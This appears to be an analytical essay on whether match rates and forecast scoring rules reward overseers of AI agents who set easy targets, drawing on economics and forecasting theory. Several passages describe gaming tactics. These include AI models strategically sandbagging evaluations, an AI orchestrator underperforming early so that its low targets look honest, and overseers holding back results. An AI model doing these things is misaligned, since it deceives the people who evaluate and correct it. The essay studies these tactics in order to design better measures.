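# Do outcome-match rates reward overseers who set easy expectations?

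## What an outcome-match rate is and how an overseer would be scored by it

People who give work to an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps with little help) often state beforehand what the finished work must do, then check whether it does. An outcome-match rate scores the supervisor by the share of cases in which the result met the expectation the supervisor had declared. Companies, schools and clinics have used similar scores to evaluate managers, teachers and clinicians. The supervisor writes the expectation, and this largely determines whether the score would suit the people and systems that oversee AI.

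In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave coding agents ten tasks in a toy web service of about 600 lines. In one task, the service refused to register anyone whose email address contained a plus sign. Some agents received an ordinary bug report, while others received a written contract that named the objective, the files they could change, the tests they should run and the acceptance criteria for the patch. Each agent worked alone in its own copy of the code and sent back a report. A script then ran tests that the agent had never seen, which the patch either passed or failed.

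Those hidden tests came from the experiment's own set-up. In everyday use the engineer who assigns the work would state what the patch must do, and the check would go against that statement. Call the result *y* and the declared expectation *t*. Then:

match rate = (number of cases in which *y* reaches *t*) ÷ (number of all cases)

An engineer who oversees 40 patches, 34 of which do what the engineer said they would, has a match rate of 85%.

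All 64 runs in Schmalbach's pilot passed, which would be a match rate of 100%, whether agents worked from a casual bug report or a careful contract. The tasks were too easy for any difference to show up in the pass rate, but the work to review was quite different. Agents with a contract listed their changed files with reasons 93% of the time, compared with 7% for those without one, and 80% of them stated known limitations, compared with none of the others. The pilot was small, and an AI assistant ran it to Schmalbach's design. At least on easy work, then, an overseer can get a perfect match rate with either good or fairly careless supervision.

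In the same experiment, the toy service came with 29 tests, and the email bug made none of them fail. The existing tests all passed at the start of eight of the ten tasks. On those eight, an engineer who declared "the existing tests will pass" would have scored a match as long as the agent didn't break any of them, even if it did no work at all.

### Three ways to count a match

In the simplest design, the overseer sets a minimum. The overseer declares that a model will answer at least 80% of test questions correctly, and any *y* at or above 80 counts as a match. A result of 81 and a result of 99 earn the same credit. The overseer can make this expectation easier to meet by lowering the minimum.

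An expectation can also be a range. Schmalbach's contract runs used about 22,700 tokens each on average (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so an engineer might declare that the next run will use between 20,000 and 25,000. A result can miss on either side of a range, so naming a low figure doesn't protect against a miss, but naming a wide range does. "Between zero and a million tokens" would match practically every run and be useless for budgeting.

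A list of criteria is the design closest to how people already use agents. *Define outcomes*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic for developers who run its agents, describes a working version. The developer writes a rubric, which might require a financial model to use five years of past revenue and include a sensitivity analysis. The agent produces the financial model, and a separate AI grader scores each criterion individually. If any criterion fails, the agent receives the grader's explanation and tries again, up to a limit of three rounds by default and twenty at most. When every criterion passes, the system records the outcome as "satisfied". The guide doesn't include a rate across sessions, but a company with the records could easily calculate one.

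With a list, the scorer must also decide how to treat near misses. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on jobs from the labour market, reports both a completion rate and a rubric score. The completion rate counts a job only if the agent meets every criterion marked critical or important, while the rubric score gives credit for the fraction of criteria met. If the agent meets nine of a job's ten criteria, all marked important, the job adds nothing to the completion rate and 0.9 to the rubric score. The completion rate has the same form as a match rate, but it scores the agent, not whoever wrote the criteria.

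The grader in Anthropic's product works in its own context window, so the working agent's reasoning cannot sway the verdict. This protects the judgement of *y* but does nothing about *t*, because the grader applies whatever rubric it receives. Anthropic advises developers to write criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" instead of "The data looks good". This is sound advice for making expectations easier to check, but it does not necessarily make them harder to meet. A column full of wrong prices would satisfy the CSV criterion.

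The rate also depends on how cases are counted. Suppose an overseer sets one large job and it fails, giving a rate of 0%. If the overseer had split the job into ten parts and nine had succeeded, the rate would be 90% for the same work. Interrupted sessions pose a similar problem, because an overseer who can drop a failing case from the count can raise the rate without changing any expectations. To be reliable, the measure would have to define in advance what a case is and which cases count.

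### Who the overseer is

The engineer in the example is a person supervising one agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat that as only one of several arrangements. In their framework, either side of a delegation may be a human or an AI system, and they expect far more delegation between AI agents in the future. *OrchVis* (2025) describes an existing system in which an AI orchestrator assigns subgoals to specialised sub-agents. A verifier checks each subgoal against conditions that the system generated earlier, and returns a yes-or-no flag and an overall satisfaction score. Calculating a match rate for the orchestrator would take little more than counting the flags.

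Institutions can also be overseers. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which is done through policy and governance or after the fact. By this distinction, a hospital board oversees a diagnostic tool if it states the error rate it expects and reviews the record a year later, even if no board member ever sees a scan.

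*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as something people do deliberately to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Several layers of people may share the work. For example, a radiologist corrects a single report, a developer watches for declining accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer can demand retraining. The definition covers only people, not AI orchestrators, but the scoring problem is much the same for both.

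Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a match rate does not measure. Declared expectations have a place in their scheme, because monitoring means comparing a system's behaviour with benchmarks, and a performance threshold fixed in advance is one kind of benchmark. But if an overseer notices that an agent is about to delete customer records and stops the run, the job does not finish, *y* falls short of *t*, and the overseer gets a miss, even though the stop may have prevented serious harm. A colleague who declared a modest expectation and never looked at the screen gets a match. The designer of the score could fix this by adding a rule that counts a justified stop as a success, but the bare formula does not include one.

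### Why anyone would want the measure

The most obvious attraction of an outcome-match rate is that it takes little effort, and almost no extra effort where people already write down their expectations and software does the checking. Tomašev and colleagues class a check on final results, such as a binary success flag, as lightweight monitoring, and continuous tracking of an agent's intermediate steps as intensive monitoring. GitHub, which hosts software projects and offers its own coding agent, advises users to include complete acceptance criteria when they assign a task. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the rubric feature, describes agents that correct their own work "without a human needing to review each attempt".

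An outcome-match rate also puts different kinds of tasks on one scale. Among the customers Anthropic lists, one grades drafts of prose against its editorial principles and another grades document reviews against internal guidelines. These grades have no natural common unit, but "met" and "not met" results can be averaged across both. A manager could therefore compare an overseer of writing agents with an overseer of coding agents, though the comparison assumes that the two set equally demanding expectations.

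Perhaps the best argument for the measure is that it makes overseers state what they expect before they see the result. Otherwise, they can look at the result and decide that it is roughly what they wanted. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, one of whom described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. Tomašev and colleagues would make a prior statement a condition of delegating. If nobody can verify a task's outcome precisely, they argue, the delegator should keep splitting the task until each piece has a check that fits it.

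### The suspicion, and two meanings of sandbagging

All of this assumes that the overseer declares an honest expectation. A result is always at least as likely to meet a low minimum as a high one, so if the reward depends only on the match rate, no target scores better than the lowest one the rules allow. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related trick among workers, where an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An overseer can inflate its match rate even on hard tasks by setting a low target.

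Suppose an overseer believes that an agent will score about 90 on a test marked out of 100. Declaring 85 would be a little cautious. Declaring 60 would set an easy expectation, one far below what the overseer thinks likely, and the budgeting literature calls the 30-point gap slack. Doing this on purpose, to be sure of a match, is target sandbagging. A pessimist who declares 60 because they expect 60 is not sandbagging, but if the agent scores 90, both overseers will have the same record. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the record, such as what other overseers expected of the same agent on the same test.

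Overseers might resist the temptation to set easy targets. Many care about the work, or answer to a boss who can see that a target is absurd. A low target may also lead to worse work, for which the overseer takes the blame later. How much these restraints offset the incentive to raise the score is an empirical question.

In AI safety, "sandbagging" usually means that a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier language models strategically underperformed on capability and safety evaluations while retaining other capabilities. In the notation above, a model that sandbags a test lowers *y*, while an overseer who sandbags a target lowers *t* and leaves *y* unchanged. An AI system that delegates work could in principle do both, underperforming on an early test so that the low targets it sets later look honest.

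### No direct record to consult

A few searches in December 2026 found no published case of anyone scoring the overseers of AI by a match rate, though they could have missed one, or a company could be doing it internally. Researchers propose different kinds of measures. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists how well people detect and override erroneous outputs, how closely they follow oversight protocols, and long-term performance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores AI supervisors by the net damage they prevent and reports false alarms alongside.

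Research in the wider field is also limited. According to the literature review in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies that use proxy measures on mostly artificial checking tasks. Evidence on whether a match rate rewards easy expectations therefore has to come partly from analogous cases, such as managers who propose their own budgets or teachers who set goals for their own pupils.

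The analogy holds to the extent that the overseer sets the target, knows more than the scorer about what is achievable, and gains something from a match. An engineer who supervises coding agents for a living could easily meet all three conditions. An AI orchestrator may not meet the last, since it has no salary or bonus. Its developers might still train it on its match rate or keep whichever version scores highest, and easy expectations could then become more common even if no system tried to game the score.

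## Theory: what a match rate rewards when the overseer sets the expectation

Suppose an overseer, Ines, gives an agent jobs that each come with 100 automatic checks. The agent passes between 60 and 100 of them, every value in that range is equally likely, and Ines knows this. Before each job she declares a minimum, *t*. For any *t* between 60 and 100:

match rate = (100 − *t*) ÷ 40

If she declares 60, she gets 100%. Declaring 64 gives her 90%, declaring 80 gives her 50%, and declaring 90 gives her 25%. (The formula treats the number of passes as continuous. Counting whole checks changes these figures by less than two percentage points.)

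P(*y* ≥ *t*) can only fall or stay level as *t* rises, whatever the distribution of *y*, because any result that reaches 80 also reaches 64. Similarly, dropping a criterion from a list cannot turn a pass into a fail. If an agent meets each of ten independent criteria 95% of the time, it meets all ten about 60% of the time, but a given five of them about 77% of the time.

So no target scores higher than the lowest permitted one, as long as the choice of *t* doesn't affect *y*. In Ines's case, every target from 0 to 60 scores 100%, so she has no reason to prefer 0. But if she is at all unsure where the bottom of the range lies, a lower target is safer.

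Suppose a second overseer, Karl, has an agent that passes between 40 and 80 checks. Karl declares 44 and gets 90%. Ines declares 80, the middle of her agent's range, and gets 50%. A ranking by match rate puts Karl well ahead, although Ines's agent passes 20 more checks on average and her declaration is a much better estimate of how many checks her agent will pass.

### What a single rate mixes together

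Overseers can reach a 90% match rate in very different ways. Ines gets it by being lenient, declaring 64 when she knows the middle result is 80. An honest pessimist who believes the middle result is 64 also gets 90%. So does an overseer who declares 80 for a better, steadier agent that passes between 78 and 98 checks.

It helps to split the margin between result and target into parts. Let μ be the agent's true average and *m* the overseer's estimate of it. Then:

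*y* − *t* = (*y* − μ) + (μ − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Whether an outcome matches the expectation depends on the sum of three terms: the luck of the particular job, the error in the overseer's estimate, and slack. A match occurs when the sum is zero or more, and the match rate records only how often this happens. If the overseer raises the target by as much as the agent improves, the rate stays the same, so the overseer gets no credit for a better agent. Better knowledge can raise or lower the rate. An overseer who foresaw every result exactly could declare it as the target and match 100% of the time with no slack, but one who badly underestimates the agent also gets a high rate.

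Researchers who study raters have a similar difficulty, since a low mark can mean poor work or a harsh marker. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied a statistical method called the many-facet Rasch model to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The model treats the log-odds of a higher rating (the logarithm of its probability relative to that of the next rating down) as a sum of separate contributions from the comment, the survey question, the rater and the step on the rating scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses an equation of the same form for ratings of summaries. A version for match rates might be:

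log-odds of a match = quality of the agent − difficulty of the task − strictness of the overseer

If Ines oversees only her own agent and Karl only his, this equation has no unique solution, because adding one unit to both Ines's strictness and her agent's quality leaves every predicted match rate unchanged. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more jobs with the same pairings will not solve it.

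To compare overseers, an employer could ask them all to declare targets for the same agents on a small common set of jobs. If Karl consistently declares 20 points less than everyone else, he is either lenient or unusually pessimistic. The hate speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol used have a similar overlap, with 70 reference comments that each received more than 200 annotations and anchored the original scale.

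To tell whether Karl is being lenient or pessimistic, the employer needs a record of what he believes. The employer could record the results as well as the matches, and ask each overseer for a separate forecast that doesn't affect their pay. If Karl forecasts 60 and declares 44, he has 16 points of slack. His forecast may not be honest either, and scoring methods such as the Brier score are designed to reward honest forecasts.

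Slack is not proof of bad faith, because an honest, cautious overseer also leaves more of it when they can predict results less precisely. An overseer who wants to be 90% sure of a match, and can predict results only to within a 40-point range, must set the expectation 16 points below the middle of that range. If the range is 10 points wide, 4 points below is enough. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a similar link among radiologists. Their model suggests that radiologists consider a missed case of pneumonia worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones sensibly diagnose it on weaker evidence. Differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in their diagnostic decisions, so it would be badly wrong to attribute all of it to differences in caution.

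### When a low target stops paying

The simplest remedy is a floor. If the employer forbids targets below 70, Ines and Karl both declare 70, and they score 75% and 25%. Both agents now face the same test, so the ranking follows the quality of their work. But the declarations no longer show what the overseers expect, and the employer has to know enough about the job to choose a useful floor, since a floor of 40 would give both Ines and Karl 100%.

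Someone else could instead approve the target. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) describes how factory managers in planned economies tended to try to convince their superiors that output would be low, to get an easier target. Planners could hire expert assessors, but Weitzman expected the two sides to keep bickering about standards. An approver who has tried the agent on similar jobs can reject a target of 60, but one who relies on Ines's reports probably can't, which gives Ines a reason to slant them.

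Declaring a low target might also have a downside for the overseer, such as losing the boss's respect. Between 60 and 100, each extra point on the target lowers Ines's match rate by 2.5 percentage points. She stays at 60 if an extra point on the target is worth less to her than that, and goes to 100 and gives up on matching if it is worth more. The choice is all-or-nothing because the results are equally likely. With a bell-shaped spread, a modest penalty for low targets moves the best target up gradually, though still not as far as the most likely result. The Soviet reform that Weitzman analysed deliberately discouraged low targets by making the bonus grow with the target.

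Honesty could also hold the target up, but it lowers the match rate, since an honest Ines who declares the middle of the range scores 50%. "Honest" also needs defining. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) discusses a warning from the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams that people asked only to "predict" something may report a mean, a median or some other point in their range of beliefs. Ines could honestly declare 80 as the middle result, or 64 as the result she can count on nine times in ten. The standard is clearer if her employer asks specifically for the nine-in-ten figure. Over many jobs, an honest and well-informed overseer should then score about 90%, and a rate of 100% is a reason for suspicion.

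The calculations so far assume that the target does not affect the work, but with people it often does. Ahn used teachers' absences in North Carolina to estimate their effort under a scheme that paid bonuses when a school's pupils made enough progress. Ahn reports that effort was low when the bonus was almost certain or almost out of reach, and high when the outcome was in doubt. If the same is true of a team that Ines supervises, a target of 60 would encourage the team to make less effort.

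This gives her a reason to set a higher target, but mainly if she cares about the work as well as the score. A higher target improves the match rate only if results rise by more than a point for every point she adds to the target. No target can score better than one the team already meets every time, so if she is scored on match rate alone, motivation can make a higher target worthwhile only when the team might miss any target she is allowed to set.

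### Ranges instead of minimums

A range of fixed width removes the advantage of declaring a low figure. Suppose Ines gets a match only if the result falls within 5 points of the figure she declares. Any figure from 65 to 95 gives her a 25% match rate, because her window covers 10 of the 40 points in the agent's range. If she declares 60, half the window lies below that range and her rate drops to 12.5%, and if she declares 50, the whole window does and her rate is zero.

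When results cluster around some value, the best window covers the range where they are densest. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, call this the modal interval. They prove that hit-or-miss scoring is essentially the only method under which reporting the modal interval always gives the best expected score. An overseer who wants a high rate therefore has to report where the result is most likely to fall, which is roughly what an employer would want to know.

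However, Karl also gets 25% if he declares any figure from 45 to 75, even though his agent is worse. The rate rises when results are more predictable. An overseer whose agent always passes between 75 and 85 checks gets 100% by declaring 80, so overseers can improve their scores by choosing routine jobs and avoiding experimental ones. They can also influence the result. If Ines has declared 80 and her agent has just passed its 80th check with an hour to spare, stopping it there is best for her score.

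Whether steering is harmful depends on the job. Weitzman noted that extra effort can pull a factory's output towards the announced target, and he counted this as a benefit because planners could then rely on the figure. For goods that other factories need as inputs, a shortage can be a disaster and a surplus is practically worthless. A token budget is a bit like that, but when the job is finding security flaws, it would be a bad idea to reward an overseer for stopping at the predicted number.

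The employer has to fix the window's width, since an overseer could otherwise name a range wide enough to match every time. A window that scales with the forecast is also flawed, though less obviously, because it gets wider as the forecast rises. Gneiting discusses a window of this kind, a proposal from survival analysis to accept a prediction of two months if death occurs between about one and four months. With a margin of plus or minus 10%, declaring 70 covers 63 to 77 and gives Ines a 35% chance of a match, while declaring 90 covers 81 to 99 and gives her a 45% chance. She would now do better to declare a high figure, whatever she believes.

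### Holding results back: the ratchet effect

When employers approve a target or set a floor, they usually look at the last result, so the overseer has a reason to interfere with the result itself. Weitzman distinguished this from the incentive to talk targets down. In what he called the static problem, managers understate what a factory can produce to get a lower target now. In the dynamic problem, they may hold back actual output because planners will use it to set the next target.

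Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. Managers have to weigh a higher reward today against a harder target tomorrow. The resulting temptation to hold back is called the ratchet effect. It isn't limited to planned economies. Bhaskar (2014) traces the idea from Berliner's 1957 work on Soviet factories to later work on capitalist firms.

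Suppose that Ines's employer sets her next minimum at whatever her agent scores today. If the agent passes 95 checks, she will have a 12.5% chance of a match next time. If she stops it at 70, her chance will be 75%. The employer loses 25 passed checks, but Ines loses nothing as long as today's target was 70 or lower. An overseer judged by a bare match rate therefore has less to lose by holding back than a manager under the standard bonus schemes that Weitzman described, which often paid something for output above the target.

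An overseer who can set *t* freely has no need to do any of this. The ratchet matters only once somebody else uses past results to limit the target, which is a natural response when overseers declare easy targets. A poorly designed remedy for low targets could therefore lead to worse work.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, worked out when a capable firm will hide its ability. Their basic model has two periods and a planner who does not know whether the firm is productive or unproductive. The planner sees the first period's output and then sets new terms. If the planner can tell from this output that the firm is productive, the new terms leave it no surplus. A productive firm therefore weighs the profit it would lose now by producing as little as an unproductive one against the profit it could keep later. If the loss is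 small enough, productive firms always hide and the planner learns nothing. If it is large enough, they always reveal themselves, and in between they hide some of the time.

Much depends on the planner's inability to promise not to use the information. Freixas and colleagues show that planners would do at least as well if they could commit in advance, but note that a planner may change the terms later, or a successor may not feel bound by them. The Soviet reform partly committed the planner by fixing the terms for a five-year plan. Weitzman thought this would make the dynamic problem much less severe but not remove it. An employer could similarly promise not to change Ines's floor for her next 50 jobs, but this would work only if she had reason to believe the promise.

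The evidence on how much people hold back is mixed. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987, *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*) show in theory that managers produce below their potential only under certain conditions. Planners can also use the ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast their average capacity is growing.

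The best field evidence here goes against the ratchet hypothesis, which says that good results lead to harder targets. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) analysed nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after good results, but managers who had done well rated their new targets as less difficult, so Matějka and colleagues rejected the hypothesis for this group. A target can rise and still get easier if the manager's prospects have improved by more. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the argument about commitment. The same pattern could hold for AI agents that improve quickly between jobs, though the surveys can't show that.

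### Lenient overseers can win without trying

Now suppose that nobody adjusts a target to raise a score. Some overseers are cautious and declare 64 for an agent like Ines's, while others habitually declare 80. On average, the cautious ones match 90% of the time and the others 50%. After ten jobs each, an overseer who declares 80 has less than a 1% chance of having a higher match rate than one who declares 64. If the employer promotes the overseers with the best match rates, it will promote the cautious ones.

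The effect grows with repeated selection. Suppose a developer tests a pool of AI orchestrators, a tenth of which tend to declare 64 while the rest declare 80. In each round, the developer copies the orchestrators in proportion to their match rates. After four rounds, the lenient orchestrators make up more than half of the pool, even though no orchestrator has changed its behaviour or represented the score as a goal.

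Gneiting simulates forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and forecasts its true average each day, while a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and an average percentage error about 18 times lower. An employer who hired on either measure would have chosen the pessimist, who knew nothing about the price and wasn't trying to game the score. The statistician did better on squared error, 5.07 to 7.61.

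## Theory: what forecast scoring rules penalise and what they leave open

Employers could pay overseers for honest probabilities instead of matches. Before each job, the overseer would declare an expectation and the probability that the agent will meet it, and the score would depend on how close that probability came to the outcome. Meteorologists developed rules of this kind in the 1950s to encourage honest forecasts. The rules work well when someone else chooses the event, but here the overseer chooses it, so easy expectations still tend to earn the best scores.

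### Why a proper rule rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If *q* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then:

Brier score = (*q* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Stating 70% costs 0.09 if the job succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

Now suppose the overseer believes the chance of success is *p* but may state something else. The expected score is:

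*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

For a fixed event, the overseer's statement cannot change the last term. The first term is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule proper if no other statement has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, so an overseer who believes 98% but states 70% raises the expected penalty, in this case from 0.0196 to 0.098.

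The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the overseer gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily. An overseer who states 100% for a job that fails scores minus infinity, while the worst Brier score is 1. The heavier penalty matters if the grader makes mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a constant share of recorded outcomes is wrong, forecasters can get a better logarithmic score by keeping their probabilities away from 0% and 100% than by reporting what they believe.

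Some reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. If the employer penalised the plain gap instead of the squared one, an overseer who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. The employer could also give credit whenever the outcome the overseer rated more likely occurs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

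### Calibration does not penalise hedging

An employer who checks only calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, can't tell whether an overseer knows anything about any particular job. An overseer whose agents succeed on 70% of jobs can be perfectly calibrated by saying "70%" before every job.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. Exactly one of the 100 becomes pope, so the calibration is perfect. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do, so this forecaster is less well calibrated, though clearly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favours the second forecaster, at about 0.0085 against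 0.0099 for the first.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 why this happens. His decomposition, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a few lines, splits the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating reliability, resolution and uncertainty starts with grouping the jobs by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the group's actual success rate, so a reliability of zero is perfect, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate. Uncertainty is the overall success rate multiplied by the overall failure rate.

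The overseer who always says 70% has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.21, for a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a second overseer has the same 100 jobs and says 90% for 60 of them and 40% for the rest, and the jobs in each group succeed at the forecast rate. Reliability is still 0, but resolution is 0.06, which lowers the score to 0.15. Hedging therefore makes the first overseer's score 0.06 worse, and a calibration check would not show the difference because both overseers have a reliability of 0.

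An employer also can't repair poor resolution. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can fix reliability afterwards but cannot improve resolution. If the jobs that an overseer rates at 60% succeed 90% of the time, the employer can learn to read "60%" as 90%. But if the overseer says "70%" about every job, the employer can't use those forecasts to tell which jobs are more likely to succeed.

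Employers should still look at reliability separately. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) explains that an overconfident forecaster can get a good Brier score by separating likely from unlikely events, but anyone weighing a probability against costs needs the probability itself to be right.

### When the overseer also picks the event

The proof above treated *p*(1 − *p*) as fixed, but an overseer who writes the expectation can change it. If the expectation has a 70% chance of being met and the overseer reports that probability honestly, the expected Brier score is 0.21. If the chance is 98%, the expected score is 0.0196, less than a tenth as much. The logarithmic score has the same weakness, with expected penalties of about 0.61 and 0.10.

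The discerning overseer from the last example scored 0.15. A colleague who declares only that the output file will open, always with 98% confidence, would easily beat that score despite having no resolution. In Murphy's terms, the colleague has reduced the uncertainty, which is supposed to describe the forecasting problem rather than the forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

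The stated probabilities do at least show that the colleague's expectations are easy, which a match rate would not. An employer might respond by accepting only expectations that the overseer rates at 70% or less. But an overseer could then declare an event with a 98% chance, rate it at 70%, and expect a penalty of 0.098, which is lower than the 0.21 expected for honestly declaring a 70% event. Over enough jobs, a calibration check would reveal the misreporting, because events rated at 70% would happen 98% of the time.

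Forecasting platforms have a milder version of the problem because their users can skip questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is below one half, should answer only questions whose probability is below *p* or above 1 − *p*. For example, someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. An honest answer to a question with probability *q* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is worse than 0.16 anywhere in that range.

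A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better, will end up with a worse average after stating any probability between 40% and 60%, whatever happens, because the best possible score for such a forecast is above 0.16. An overseer can write easy questions instead of having to find them, as a platform user does.

The choice of question matters more in practice when questions vary more in difficulty, and they can vary a lot. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models on one set of forecasting questions. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, but an overseer in a similar position would gain far more from choosing easier questions than from forecasting better.

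By the same arithmetic, overseers get little credit for foreseeing rare failures. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin flips scores 0.125. One who gives every rare event a 5% chance but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1. If the rare events were an agent deleting customer records, most employers would prefer the first forecaster.

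Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, noted that proper scoring rules ignore which questions a person chose, and asked whether those choices carry information about the person's ability. In recent work, AI forecasters sometimes choose part of what they will be scored on. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast events, agents pick one option in a multiple-choice question and state their confidence in it. The benchmark's version of the Brier score uses only that confidence. Suppose an agent gives four options chances of 40%, 30%, 28% and 2%. Picking the favourite and stating 40% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.24, while picking the 2% option and stating 2% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.0196. The benchmark also reports accuracy, which would reveal this strategy.

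*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a score that rewards accuracy as well as honesty when a model writes its own answer. One formula with this property gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. An honest forecaster's expected score is then *p*², so the best choice is the answer most likely to be right. This is sensible when someone else has set the question. If overseers wrote their own expectations, it would strengthen the incentive to choose easy ones, because the expected reward would rise from 0.49 for a 70% event to 0.96 for a 98% one.

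An overseer may also be able to affect the outcome. An overseer who states a 30% chance of success will lose 0.49 if the job succeeds and only 0.09 if it fails, so they have a reason to let it fail. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses a related case in which the forecaster predicts the result of each available action and the forecasts determine which action is taken. It proves that a reward can encourage both a good choice and an honest forecast if it is the value of the result plus a forecasting bonus. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. Applied loosely to overseers, this means rewarding them mainly for the agent's work and only a little for predicting it.

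### Ranges and whole distributions

Counting how often results fall inside a declared range rewards wide ranges, so the interval score charges for width as well as misses. For a range that should contain the result 90% of the time, with equal chances of missing on each side:

interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside

A lower score is better here too. The multiplier is 2 divided by the permitted share of misses, so it is 40 for a 95% range.

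Ines's agent passes between 60 and 100 checks, and her honest 90% range is 62 to 98. The penalty for that range is 36 points for width plus an average of 2 for misses, or 38 in total. Declaring 0 to 100 would guarantee a hit but carry a penalty of 100. The penalty would be 40 for declaring 60 to 100, and would average 70 for an overconfident 70 to 90.

Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of making 95% ranges for a simulated quantity whose volatility changed over time. Over 100,000 forecasts, each method's ranges contained the result about 95% of the time, so this rate could not distinguish the methods. The method that followed the current volatility had ranges with an average width of 4.00 and an average penalty of 9.55. The one that ignored current conditions had wider ranges, averaging 5.45, and a penalty of 16.09. The third had the narrowest ranges on average, at 3.79, but a higher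 penalty than the first, at 10.64, because its range shrank to a single point just when the result was hardest to predict.

The employer can reliably elicit a 90% range by asking for two figures, one that the result has a 5% chance of falling below and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) reports that no scoring rule can reliably elicit the shortest range that has a 90% chance of containing the result.

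A forecaster can also give a whole distribution, stating the chance of every possible result. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery describe the aim as maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means making forecasts as concentrated as possible while keeping the stated chances in line with what happens.

Their simulation shows why calibration alone is too weak a test. An "ideal" forecaster knew the current conditions, while a "climatological" forecaster gave the same long-run distribution every time. Over 10,000 forecasts, the ideal forecaster's 90% ranges contained 90.0% of results and had an average width of 3.29. The climatological forecaster's contained 90.7% but had an average width of 4.65. A third forecaster gave each task at random to one of three biased students, and its 90% ranges still contained 89.5% of results.

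The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) accounts for both calibration and sharpness. It applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results, so the overseer has no threshold to choose. Lower scores are better, and the ideal forecaster averaged 0.56, compared with 0.78 for the climatological forecaster.

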